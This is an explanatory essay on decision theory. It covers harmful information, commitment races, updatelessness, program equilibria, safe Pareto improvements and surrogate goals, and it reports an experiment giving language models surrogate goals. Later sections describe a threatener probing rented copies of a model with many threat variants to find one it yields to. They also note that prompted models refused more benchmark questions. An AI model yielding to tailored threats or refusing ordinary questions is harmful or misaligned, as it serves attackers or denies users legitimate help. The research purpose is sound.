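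A driver can also wear a blindfold to defend against an opponent who might throw out their steering wheel. An opponent who knows the driver won't see this gains nothing by doing it. Here the driver does better by knowing less, which seems to conflict with a well-known theorem.

### When free information does harm

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good argued that an agent never lowers its expected utility by gathering free information before it acts. Let *e* stand for the possible answers to some question, *P*(*e*) for their probabilities, and EU(*a* given *e*) for the expected utility of act *a* if the answer is *e*. Good's theorem rests on this inequality:

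maxₐ Σ *P*(*e*) × EU(*a* given *e*) ≤ Σ *P*(*e*) × maxₐ EU(*a* given *e*)

The agent picks one act to cover every answer on the left side, while on the right it learns the answer first and then picks the best act for it. The right side can't be smaller, because the agent could still pick the same act whatever the answer. For the patient with the two medicines, the left side is 6 and the right side is 9.6, so a free test is worth 3.6.

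*Don't Look Now* (Ahmed and Salow 2017) examines the theorem's assumptions. The agent must expect to update its beliefs properly and then maximise expected utility. Making the observation must not affect any event on which the success of the agent's acts depends. This last assumption fails when other people respond to what the agent knows, or to whether it will look.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) illustrates the failure with two firms that make the same product. Suppose the price is 120 minus their total output, and production costs nothing. If they choose their outputs without seeing each other's, each produces 40 in equilibrium, the price is 40, and each earns 1,600. Now suppose one firm, the follower, sees the other's output before choosing its own. The leader produces 60, because it knows the follower's best response to 60 is 30. The price falls to 30. The leader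 earns 1,800 and the follower earns 900, so seeing the leader's output costs the follower 700.

Once the leader has produced 60, however, the follower is better off looking, because without looking it would produce 40 and earn only 800. So Good's reasoning holds as long as the leader's output is fixed, and the harm comes from the leader knowing that the follower will look. Neyman (1991) points out in *The positive value of information* that the usual examples of harmful information compare the equilibria of two separate games. If both situations are placed within one larger game, and only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off at equilibrium. A leader who couldn't tell whether the follower was looking would have to choose the same output either way, and the follower would then gain by looking.

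A predictor can give a causal agent a reason to pay to avoid irrelevant information. In an example from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, an agent may take a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the agent would look, or $2 in the white box if she predicted that it wouldn't, and left the other box empty. The agent considers the two predictions equally likely. If it doesn't look, it will take the white box, which is worth $1 on average. If it looks, it will conclude that she predicted this and take the black box, which is worth only 50 cents on average by the beliefs it has before looking. A causal agent would therefore pay up to 50 cents not to learn whether it is raining, although the weather has no bearing on either box.

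Ahmed and Salow propose a safer principle than Good's: an agent should make its act depend on the answer to a question whenever it can do so freely. Ignoring the answer counts as one way of depending on it, so the agent keeps every option it had before. The follower in the duopoly lacks this freedom if it chooses afresh after seeing the leader's output, because it will then always produce its best response to that output. If the follower could bind itself to produce 40 whatever it saw, and let the leader know this, it would earn 1,600 again.

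### An adviser that cannot keep quiet

Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, show how the same problem can affect an AI system that knows more than the person it is helping. In one of their games, a defender is strong or weak with equal probability, and an attacker chooses how hard to attack. The AI knows which type the defender is and can prove it publicly. In each pair, the first number is the defender's payoff and the second is the attacker's:

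| Defender | Major attack | Minor attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0, −2 | 2, 1 | 3, 2 |
| Weak | −10, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 0 |

Without the AI, the attacker doesn't know the defender's type. Its expected payoff is 0.5 from a major attack, 1.5 from a minor attack and 1 from no attack, so it launches a minor attack and the defender gets 2.

With the AI present, the defender would still get 2 if the AI always kept quiet. But when the AI sees that the defender is strong, it does better to reveal this, because the attacker then stays away and the defender gets 3. The attacker expects this, so it takes silence to mean that the defender is weak and launches a major attack. A strong defender gets 3 and a weak one gets −10, for an average of −3.5. The defender would be 5.5 better off without the AI, even though the AI is honest, well informed and on the defender's side.

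Private advice can backfire too. In another game, the defender can guess which of two equally likely states is the true one, or decline to guess. A wrong guess gives the defender −10. The attacker has two moves. Against the first, the defender gets 2 for a correct guess and 1 for declining. Against the second, the defender gets 4 for a correct guess and 3 for declining. Without the AI, the defender declines and the attacker's best response is the second move, so the defender gets 3. If the AI can privately reveal the state, the defender will guess correctly. The attacker foresees this and switches to the first move, so the defender gets 2. The AI's answer raises the defender's payoff by 1 against either move, but the attacker's switch lowers it by 2.

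In both games, the AI could restore the original result by committing in advance to reveal nothing, if the attacker knew of the commitment. A resolute or updateless AI could do this if the attacker could predict it, but an AI that chose its message afresh after seeing the state could not. Mattsson and colleagues constructed these examples, and had to go outside zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss, to find them. The examples prove that an informed adviser can need the power to commit, but they don't measure how often real advisers would need it.

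The commitment to silence is also unusually safe, because the AI knows every payoff and the odds of each state, and no other party is trying to commit first. An agent in a commitment race often has to choose a policy without that knowledge.

### Learning and strategic advantage

The researcher Martín Soto argues that such agents face an unavoidable trade-off. An agent that lets its acts depend on what it learns can respond well to whatever happens, but others can steer it by choosing what it will learn. Fixing its acts in advance prevents this, but the agent may then do the wrong thing.

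In Chicken, a driver who waits to see what the other does, and drives straight only if the other swerves, will never crash. But anyone who knows the driver has this policy can safely drive straight and win. A driver committed to driving straight wins against opponents who predict this and respond sensibly, but crashes into the rest. Which policy is better depends on how many opponents are of each kind, which the driver has to estimate in advance.

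The trade-off extends to mathematical facts. Suppose that in counterfactual mugging, Omega uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin, and asks for the $100 if the digit is even. An agent that has not calculated the digit can consider odd and even equally likely, so the policy of paying is worth $450 to it, as with the coin. An agent that calculates the digit first and finds that it is even will see no reason to pay. To pay anyway, it must choose by a prior that gives a 50% chance to something it now knows to be mathematically impossible. Theorists call this logical updatelessness. Functional decision theory already faced the problem of impossible suppositions, and logical updatelessness makes that problem harder to avoid.

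Mathematical facts matter in races because an agent can learn about an opponent just by thinking. Another program's behaviour follows from its code, and the incentives in a game follow from its payoffs. A driver who thinks long enough about Chicken may work out that the other driver will dare, and will then want to swerve. A driver who foresees this may prefer to commit before thinking any further. If both drivers reason this way, each tries to decide after less thought than the other.

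Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* proposes a compromise that uses a logical inductor, an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them the longer it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the results to choose a policy, which then specifies how to use the results of running it for longer. In the pi example, the policy could be to pay Omega regardless of the digit and to use the true digit for everything else. Demski shows that this handles several problems that seem to require logical updatelessness, but does not expect it to provide the insight that a real solution would. Someone still has to decide how long the first run should be, because the agent will choose its policy from poor estimates if the run is too short, and may first learn something it would have been better off ignoring if the run is too long.

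An agent can't avoid this problem by learning everything first and deciding afterwards which facts to use. If that decision depends on what it has learned, others can still influence the decision. Otherwise, the agent could have decided at the start, and is simply being updateless. An agent that knew exactly which problems lay ahead could list the right uses of each fact in advance. Most agents don't know this, and Soto concludes that no rule can settle what every agent should update on, regardless of its beliefs.

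One suggested rule is that the agent should update on everything it calculates but nothing it observes. Such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking, and it would still pay the driver in the desert and pay Omega after a coin toss. It would lose out when Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin toss, but that loss may be acceptable if such cases are rare. Soto doubts that calculations and observations can always be told apart. Even if they can, other agents might not follow the rule, and those that ignored the agent's calculations could still gain an advantage over it.

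### Does an updateless agent have to fear information?

Yudkowsky rejects the idea that updateless agents would avoid learning things. He says such an agent takes in new information and then does what its past self would have wanted it to do in that situation. Since learning a fact never forces the agent to act on it, learning can hurt the agent only if someone punishes it for having learned, and he thinks others would lose by doing this. Schwarz's window is close to this exception, because the predictor pays agents less if they look, whatever they do with what they see.

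Soto agrees with most of this, and says that describing updateless agents as scared of information was a caricature. They can learn whatever they like, but they have to use their prior to decide whether their acts should depend on what they learn, and they can get this wrong.

The two firms show why Yudkowsky's point doesn't remove the difficulty. A follower that has bound itself to produce 40 can watch the leader without harm, as long as the leader takes that commitment into account. If the leader has already bound itself to produce 60, the price is 20, and the follower earns 800 instead of the 900 it would have earned by giving way. If both firms have bound themselves to the leader's output of 60, the price is zero and neither earns anything. In both cases, the follower knows exactly what is happening and still produces the amount it committed to.

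Yudkowsky expects highly capable agents to find policies that give nobody a reason to get ahead of them in this way. Soto sees no good argument that they would all find compatible policies. A capable agent can easily beat a person at Go, but however capable it becomes, beating a copy of itself stays hard because the copy improves too. Soto thinks bargaining may be similar, because better reasoning gives agents better ways to cooperate but also better ways to get a larger share. Agents that start with different priors may commit to different policies before they have learned enough to agree.

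It's also unclear which kind of agent would prosper in the long run. An agent that commits to dare is betting heavily on its prior about whether opponents will yield. Even if that prior is right and opponents yield 90% of the time, the agent has only about a 35% chance of getting through ten games of Chicken without a crash. If a crash destroys the agent, agents that commit like this will become rare, even though each commitment looked worthwhile on its own. But agents that always give way may lose so much to the others that they don't last either.

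### Possibilities the agent had not thought of

The agents so far have had poor estimates of the possibilities, but an agent may also fail to think of a possibility at all. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, ask what an updateless agent should do when it discovers such a possibility after committing. Its prior gives no guidance about the possibility, and the agent can't simply update on the discovery, because it had no probability to revise.

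They distinguish two kinds of updateless agent. A closed-minded agent ignores the discovery and keeps following its policy. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had if it had been aware of the possibility from the start. It then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior, as far as its past acts allow.

Their example is a version of Chicken in which a predictor forecasts the policy of a driver, Alice, and moves first. Alice sees the move before making her own. A normal predictor swerves if she forecasts that Alice will dare whatever happens, and dares if she forecasts that Alice would yield. Alice therefore commits to always daring. But the predictor may instead be a "crazy" type, who dares whatever she forecasts. This type could also be a rational agent with unusual preferences, or one that has already committed to daring for reasons of fairness that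 Alice has never considered.

Let *c* be the prior probability that the predictor is crazy. With the same payoffs as before, Alice's two policies are worth:

- Always dare: (1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (−10) = 1 − 11*c*
- Yield if the predictor dares: −1

Always daring is better if *c* is below 2/11, or about 18%. This is equivalent to the earlier threshold, since the other side then yields with probability above 9/11. Macé and colleagues give winning a value of 0 instead of 1, which lowers the threshold to 1/10.

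Suppose Alice commits to always daring before it occurs to her that crazy predictors might exist. The predictor dares, and she thinks of the possibility for the first time. If she is closed-minded, she dares too and crashes. If she is open-minded, she asks what *c* should have been. If her answer is 50%, always daring would have been worth −4.5, so she yields. If her answer is 5%, always daring would have been worth 0.45, so she still dares. A normal predictor would have foreseen this and swerved, so she knows she is about to crash, much like the agent that sees the bomb in the left-hand box. An agent that responded only to what it saw would yield in both cases.

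| Alice's way of choosing | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Wins 1 | Crashes, −10 |
| Open-minded, revised prior of 50% | Yields, −1 | Yields, −1 |
| Open-minded, revised prior of 5% | Wins 1 | Crashes, −10 |

The second row shows how being open-minded hurts Alice. A normal predictor foresees that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors and yield. So the normal predictor also dares, and beats Alice, who would have won if she had been closed-minded.

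### Commitments that their makers can revoke

An open-minded agent's commitments may therefore have less force than a closed-minded agent's. A driver who throws out the steering wheel but keeps a spare can still steer. Anyone who knows that an agent revises its policy on discovering new possibilities has a reason to show it frightening ones. For example, a rival might adopt a wild policy just so the agent learns that such policies exist and starts making allowances for them. If several agents do this, they are in a commitment race again.

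Macé and colleagues consider an agent that refuses to revise its policy whenever doing so would let others exploit it. In the example, this agent always dares, so it crashes into crazy predictors even when it believes it should have expected to meet many of them. They show that an agent cannot always both avoid this kind of exploitation and follow the policy that is best by its revised prior, and they prefer that it follow the policy. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and given them a 50% chance, she would have chosen to yield, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that. Being open-minded therefore leaves her no worse off than an agent that knew all the possibilities from the start.

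This defence depends on how well Alice sets her revised prior. If she gives a 50% chance to every new possibility someone shows her, others can talk her out of almost any commitment. She would do better to ask how common crazy predictors are likely to be, given how such agents come about, and whether someone had a motive for making her think of them. Macé and colleagues leave open how an agent should set such priors, especially for mathematical facts. *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) also supports the open-minded approach and applies it to AI alignment.

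An open-minded agent may also lack self-endorsement. Macé and colleagues note that it might want to become closed-minded if that took less computation, or if it expected to acquire beliefs that it would now reject. It might also want to if others responded differently to the two kinds of agent. A fixed policy is easier to simulate than one that changes with each discovery, so a closed-minded agent may more easily convince others that it will not back down. That would bring back the pressure to commit early that made open-mindedness attractive.

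However, an agent need not treat all its commitments alike. Kokotajlo suggests that it could start with a cautious commitment to study bargaining in general and put off thinking about what particular rivals might have committed to until it has found a good way of dealing with them. It would keep learning without giving rivals much influence over its decisions. Soto thinks a newly built AI would find a few commitments clearly worth making early, a few clearly harmful, and most too uncertain to judge. The more promising commitments include safe Pareto improvements, which change how a conflict plays out without leaving any party worse off than it would have been.

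## Commitments that limit the harm of threats

An agent that refuses every unfair demand suffers a large loss when someone makes one anyway, but always giving in encourages more of them. Several proposed policies fall between these extremes. Some make unfair demands unprofitable without requiring the agent to refuse every one. Others leave demands just as profitable but reduce the damage when the two sides fail to agree.

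### Graded refusal

Under Yudkowsky's policy for dividing $10, a responder who considers $5 each fair accepts larger demands just rarely enough to make them unprofitable. If the proposer wants to keep $6, for example, the responder accepts 83% of the time and gets 0.83 × 4 = $3.32 on average. *Ultimatum game*, a reference page that works through this case, also reports how often people in one experiment accepted low offers. They refused more often than the policy requires:

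| Proposer keeps | Acceptance under the policy | Proposer expects | Acceptance by people | Proposer expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 83% | $4.98 | 79% | $4.74 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.97 | 45% | $3.15 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.96 | 27% | $2.16 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.95 | 20% | $1.80 |

Refusing low offers more often can make sense if some responders are easy to exploit. Suppose most responders accept a $3 offer 70% of the time, which earns the proposer $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 accepts it 90% of the time instead, the average across all responders rises above $5. A proposer who cannot tell the responders apart then does better by offering everyone $3.

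The policy wastes money when two agents sincerely disagree about what is fair. *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an example using four rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Over the four rounds, they earn 12 each by always cooperating and 8 each by never cooperating. The first agent thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks it should get 13 and the first 11. Yudkowsky's principle is to accept an unfair bargain only if the other side also does worse than it would have under a fair one. The two might therefore settle on 10 for the first agent and 11 for the second. Both then get less than under either agent's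 idea of fairness, but more than the 8 they would get by never cooperating.

In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggests giving each agent what the other considers its fair share, here 11 and 12. Both would gain, but each agent's view of fairness would then affect only the other's payoff, so an agent could cut the other's share, or threaten to, without reducing its own. Armstrong had also proved that no bargaining rule can both always avoid waste and give agents no reason to misreport their preferences. Yudkowsky accepts a little waste to remove the incentive to exaggerate.

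The same method works in Chicken. As before, winning is worth 1, yielding −1 and crashing −10. If both drivers swerve, each gets 0, which counts here as the fair outcome. If a driver yields to a committed opponent 90% of the time, the opponent expects 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 and so gains nothing by committing. If the opponent commits anyway, the driver loses 1.9 on average, compared with 1 by always yielding and 10 by never yielding.

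Graded refusal deters other parties only if they can predict it and the agent knows roughly what their payoffs are. Nobody should turn down an "unfair" harvest from a field, because refusing does not change what the field yields. The policy also offers less protection when the threatened harm is large compared with the demand. In the blackmail game, the target must refuse more than two-thirds of the time to make a binding threat unprofitable, and it suffers the full harm each time it refuses.

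### Agents that read each other's code

Agents can sometimes avoid these losses by making their commitments depend on each other's. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described games in which each player submits a program that reads the other players' programs and then chooses an action. In a program equilibrium, no player could gain by submitting a different program. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. Each then earns 3, while a player who switched to any other program would earn at most 2.

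This equilibrium is fragile, because two programs that differ by one harmless line will defect against each other. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses two sturdier designs. The first cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, but proving anything about a large neural network may be impossible. The second cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated opponent's action.

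Two such programs simulate each other in a chain until one cooperates immediately, and that cooperation passes back up the chain. If ε is 5%, the chain contains 19 simulations on average. A program that always defects earns 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 2 = 2.15 against this design, less than the 3 it would earn by cooperating. With three or more players, each simulation can start several others, and the process may never finish. Cooper and colleagues solve this by having the programs use random numbers to limit the simulation depth in advance.

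Most AI agents are not short, readable programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) therefore has language models write policies as ordinary code and interpret the code of others. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) studies language models in similar games.

Simulation can build trust even if only one side can simulate the other. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) imagine that Alice can entrust $100,000 to a company's AI. If the AI is honest, she and the company gain $25,000 each. If it is not, the company takes everything. Without simulation, Alice leaves her money in the bank, where it earns no interest. Suppose she can pay $7,000 to test a copy of the AI, which cannot tell that she is testing it. In one equilibrium, the company makes the AI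 dishonest only 7% of the time, and Alice tests it five times in six and otherwise trusts it without testing. She gains $16,250 on average and the company gains $25,000.

But simulation can also give the simulated agent a new way to make threats. In another of their games, the first number in each pair is player 1's payoff:

| Player 1 | Player 2 goes left | Player 2 goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
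| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Player 2 does better by going left whatever player 1 does, so if neither can see the other's choice, player 1 expects left, goes down and gets 2. Now suppose player 2 knows that player 1 will simulate it for free and respond. If player 2 goes right, player 1 must go up to avoid getting nothing, so player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets 2. Going right would be an empty threat if player 1 could not see it. Like the firm that watches its rival's output, player 1 would be better off if player 2 knew that player 1 could not look. Kovařík and colleagues also find games in which simulation harms both players, because they can cooperate only if the simulated player keeps something private.

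These results assume that the simulation is accurate. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) points out that an AI may use a source of randomness that the simulator cannot predict.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Tennenholtz proved that when players can read each other's code, program equilibria can support any achievable outcome that gives each player at least the lowest payoff the others can force on it. These outcomes include very unequal ones, so reading each other's code does not settle who gets what, and players who expect different equilibria can still end up in conflict.

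DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, illustrate this with two AI assistants arranging a meeting for their principals, the people they act for. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, slot 2 is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants name different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0. Each assistant insists on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way, so the meeting never happens.

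A Pareto improvement leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. Oesterheld and Conitzer introduced safe Pareto improvements in 2022 for people who let agents play a game on their behalf. The improvement is safe because it holds however the agents would otherwise have played. DiGiovanni and colleagues define it for programs. Let *p* be the programs the players would have used, *f*(*p*) the changed programs, and *U*ᵢ player *i*'s payoff. Then *f* is a safe Pareto improvement if

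*U*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *U*ᵢ(*p*)

for every player and every *p*, and at least one player does strictly better for some *p*. For example, two parties about to fight over territory could instead hold a lottery that gives each the same chance of getting it as the war would have.

The assistants can achieve such an improvement by renegotiating. Each keeps its original program as a default and works out what the two defaults would do together. If the result is wasteful and both assistants would replace it with the same better outcome, they switch to that outcome. Otherwise they follow their defaults. In this example, they could replace every mismatch with slot 3.

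They still have to agree on the replacement. DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept, and this set can depend on the other program. They call an outcome efficient if no alternative Pareto-improves on it, and they prove that players have no reason to hold out for so much that either gets less than its worst payoff in any efficient outcome. In the example, that minimum is 1 for each player, which slot 3 provides. The proof assumes that players are certain nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate, and it cannot guarantee them more than this minimum.

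The prospect of renegotiation may also make the assistants bargain harder. Let *q* be the probability that the other assistant gives way. Without renegotiation, insisting is worth 3*q* and giving way is worth 1 − *q*, so an assistant should insist only if *q* is above ¼. If every mismatch leads to slot 3, insisting is worth 1 + 2*q* and giving way is worth 1, so insisting is better whenever *q* is above zero. The guarantee compares outcomes for the same default programs, so it does not cover a change in those programs.

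Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, avoid this by changing all the payoffs in proportion. In their version of Chicken, player 2 can also concede, which gives player 1 a payoff of 8 and player 2 nothing. Player 2 would never do this by choice, because swerving is always better. Before playing, the two sign a binding agreement. Each will write "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper, and what they do in the real game will depend on what both have written:

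| Written choices | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Player 1 dares, player 2 swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Player 1 swerves, player 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If player 1 writes "dare" and player 2 writes "swerve", player 2 concedes in the real game and player 1 hands over 3 of the 8. If both write "dare", they randomise, crashing with probability 5/12 and otherwise both swerving, for an average payoff of −2. Each payoff *v* becomes 0.5*v* + 2.5. Expected utility maximisers rank their options the same way after such a change, so the agreement gives them no reason to bargain harder or softer.

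This agreement can succeed because it helps both players whatever they expect, whereas an agreement to toss a coin over who swerves would fail if each player expected to win without it. The benefit depends on the assumption that the players play the written game as they would have played the original, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states formally. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made safe Pareto improvements substantially more common in randomly generated games.

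*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues that these agreements can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring a shared idea of fairness. But agents may first make commitments that rule these agreements out. In DiGiovanni's example, two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource before either can check what the other has done. Better commitment technology would make this commitment race more dangerous unless the AIs made their demands compatible with a later safe Pareto improvement.

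### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is a safe Pareto improvement that one side can try to introduce alone. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann describes the added goal as a "honeypot" that draws threats away from what the agent originally cared about.

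*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, whose AI agent makes business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking Bob's business unless he leaves the local market. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of driving Bob out. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, she loses $100 but Bob's business is unharmed.

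The numbers from the blackmail game show what Bob gains. Suppose Alice demands 10, carrying out either threat would cost her 5, and the agent gives in to half of all threats:

- Threat against the original goal: Alice expects 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, and Bob loses 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 100 = 55.
- Threat against the surrogate goal: Alice still expects 2.5, but Bob loses only 0.5 × 10 = 5.

A surrogate goal is not meant to discourage threats, and Bob still pays as often as before. But he does not have to judge how strong his bargaining position is, and unlike a commitment to refuse every threat, the goal does not make Alice worse off.

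### An experiment with language models

In April 2026, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues published the first experiment on giving language models a surrogate goal. They built 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about him. Each scenario also has a surrogate version, in which the threatener would burn the same amount of money, and a pointless version, in which the threatener would, for example, spend the money on pineapple pizzas. The researchers sampled 20 responses per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

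In preliminary trials, the models' default behaviour caused two problems. Some models seemed inclined never to give in, so they trivially reacted alike to real and pointless threats. Others often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. The researchers suspect that truly pointless threats are rare in training text, since people usually threaten things that the target wants to prevent. They wrote a longer prompt telling the models to ignore ineffective threats and give in to highly effective ones, with examples of each. The baseline in the experiment therefore reflects these instructions as well as the models' own tendencies.

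They compared four methods:

- **Prompting.** The prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning.** Further training teaches the model to answer surrogate threats as it would answer the matching ordinary threats.
- **Three-step scaffolding.** Ordinary code calls the model three times, each time without the earlier conversation. The model checks whether the scenario contains a surrogate threat, translates any such threat into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation.
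- **Three-step scaffolding with fine-tuned translation.** This adds training for the translation step.

In the third step of the scaffolding, the model does not know that the original threat was to burn money. If it knew, it might refuse because no real harm would follow. If it detects and translates the threat correctly, it has to respond as it would to an ordinary threat.

The main measure compared how often the model gave in to the surrogate threat with the method in place and how often it had given in to the ordinary threat before. It was the squared difference between these two probabilities, averaged over the scenarios. A change from 60% to 50%, for instance, would count as 0.01 for that scenario. Small samples exaggerate such differences. If a model gives in exactly half the time, two sets of 20 responses would have a squared difference of 0.025 on average by chance. The researchers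 subtracted an estimate of this error, so some of their results are slightly below zero.

Fine-tuning matched the original responses best, three-step scaffolding was close behind, and prompting did much worse. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, using about two-thirds of the scenarios for training and the rest for testing. Training it on its own answers worked better than using answers from GPT-4, a stronger model. In the three-step method, GPT-3.5 often refused to translate threats and produced usable results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

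A surrogate goal should not change anything else the agent does. Another 1,216 scenarios tested whether the models would now try to save money from burning when nobody was making a threat:

| Method | Match with original responses | Change when nobody makes a threat | Other side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Poor | Just over 5 percentage points with written reasoning, over 10 without | Changed responses to ordinary threats; lower benchmark scores for some models |
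| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points | Little or none on ordinary threats and benchmarks |
| Three-step scaffolding | Close second | 1 to 5 points | Little or none on ordinary threats and benchmarks |

The benchmarks covered general knowledge, mathematics, coding and truthfulness. With the simple prompt, Claude 3 Opus did much worse on some of them, mostly because it refused more questions. GPT-4's ability scores did not drop much, but it refused far more often when the researchers asked whether it agreed with statements about goals and values. Taking side effects into account, the researchers favour three-step scaffolding.

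The models date from 2023 and 2024, so their default behaviour is weak evidence of how current systems behave. The comparison of methods may be more relevant to current systems, since the scaffolding's main advantage comes from hiding information from the model. But the scenarios allowed only two responses, giving in or refusing, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. In practice, Bob might answer hostile advertisements with a campaign of his own, and it is unclear what the equivalent response to burning money would be. No threatener took part, so the experiment did not test whether surrogate goals change what people threaten.

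### Will threateners take the bait?

Alice has to believe that the agent will give in to the new threat as often as to the old one. Bob has a reason to make the agent refuse the new threat, because burning money does him no harm. If Alice expects the agent to give in to only 30% of threats to burn money, such a threat is worth 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 5 = −0.5 to her, and she will threaten the advertisements instead. Like the hitchhiker, Bob benefits if others predict that his agent will keep to the policy, but once Alice has made her threat, he would rather it broke the policy. An agent that truly disliked the burning would give in without needing to be resolute, but one that only followed Bob's instructions would have to be resolute or, as in the three-step method, not know which threat it had received. Alice would also need evidence that Bob had not secretly switched the method off.

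Even if Alice believes it, she has no reason to prefer the surrogate threat, because both threats are worth 2.5 to her. Bob could make the agent slightly less willing to give in to threats against the original goal. If it gave in to 45% of those, they would be worth only 1.75 to her, and she would threaten to burn money instead. But if a careless threatener ignored the surrogate goal, Bob would lose 0.45 × 10 + 0.55 × 100 = 59.5 on average instead of 55. Oesterheld and colleagues tested only the version that treats both threats alike. They expected that version to be harder to build.

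Bob may also misjudge what each threat would cost Alice to carry out. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* identifies such private information as a major obstacle, and Baumann's *Surrogate goals and private information* (2019) models a threatener who alone knows how much carrying out each threat would damage her reputation or provoke others. Suppose the agent gives in to half of all threats and burning money costs Alice 5, so that threatening to burn money is worth 2.5 to her on average. If the advertisements would cost her 8, threatening them was worth only 1, so the surrogate goal gives her a better threat and may lead her to make more threats. If the advertisements would cost her only 2, threatening them is worth 4, and she will keep threatening them.

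## How present language models respond to predictors and threats

Alice may know more than Bob about how much her threats would hurt her, while Bob may find it hard to keep his agent's responses private. If the agent runs on a language model that anyone can rent, then before contacting Bob, Alice can describe her threat to the same model as often as she likes and see whether it gives in.

### Testing copies before making a demand

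A language model's response depends on its trained parameters, the text it receives and partly on chance, so two copies that receive the same text respond alike on average but not every time. A threatener can test copies to estimate how often the model gives in. In the blackmail game, a bound threatener gains only if the target gives in more than a third of the time. If a model gives in 13% of the time, it will give in about 13 times in 100 tests and almost never more than 25, so she will leave it alone. If it refuses in all 100 tests, it probably gives in less than 3% of the time.

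When the threatened harm was ten times the demand, refusing threats was the better policy only if threateners' forecasts were more than about 91% accurate. Forecasts of human targets will rarely be that accurate, but tests on copies of a consistent model could be. However, a threatener can also use these tests to look for weaknesses, by writing 100 versions of her threat and sending the one that works best on the copies. If the model refuses 99 versions and gives in to one, it will mostly receive that one, so its average refusal rate is a poor measure of how safe it is.

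Her copy may also differ from Bob's agent. As *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* points out, an exact copy needs the same underlying model, numerical precision, surrounding software and instructions. Alice is least likely to have the instructions, which Bob can keep secret.

Because copies of a model share their parameters, a developer who trains it to give in to threats or refuse them sets that policy for all its users. If tests show that the model gives in, everyone who uses it in a similar way becomes a more attractive target. The developer therefore has reason to compare whole policies, as the designer of a hitchhiking robot would, even though each user who received a threat might prefer their own copy to give in.

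Training does not necessarily find the best policy, though. The infra-Bayesian agent's designers wrote a procedure for comparing policies, whereas a language model gets its policy from training. Suppose a developer trains copies on the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before (3 each for cooperating, 2 each for defecting, and 5 and 0 when only one defects). The training pairs each response with a random response from another copy and reinforces the responses that score above average. If half the copies cooperate, a cooperator scores 1.5 on average and a defector scores 3.5. Defection therefore becomes more common until every copy defects and gets 2, although they would all get 3 by cooperating. This happens because the training scores each response with the others held fixed, as happened with the learning agents that James Bell and colleagues studied.

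### Questions about Newcomb-like problems

In December 2024, Caspar Oesterheld and others published a study that asked language models multiple-choice questions about such problems. According to *Every major LLM is a 1-box smoking thirder*, a post that reviews this work, models that understood decision theory better and models that did better on general tests of ability were both more likely to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

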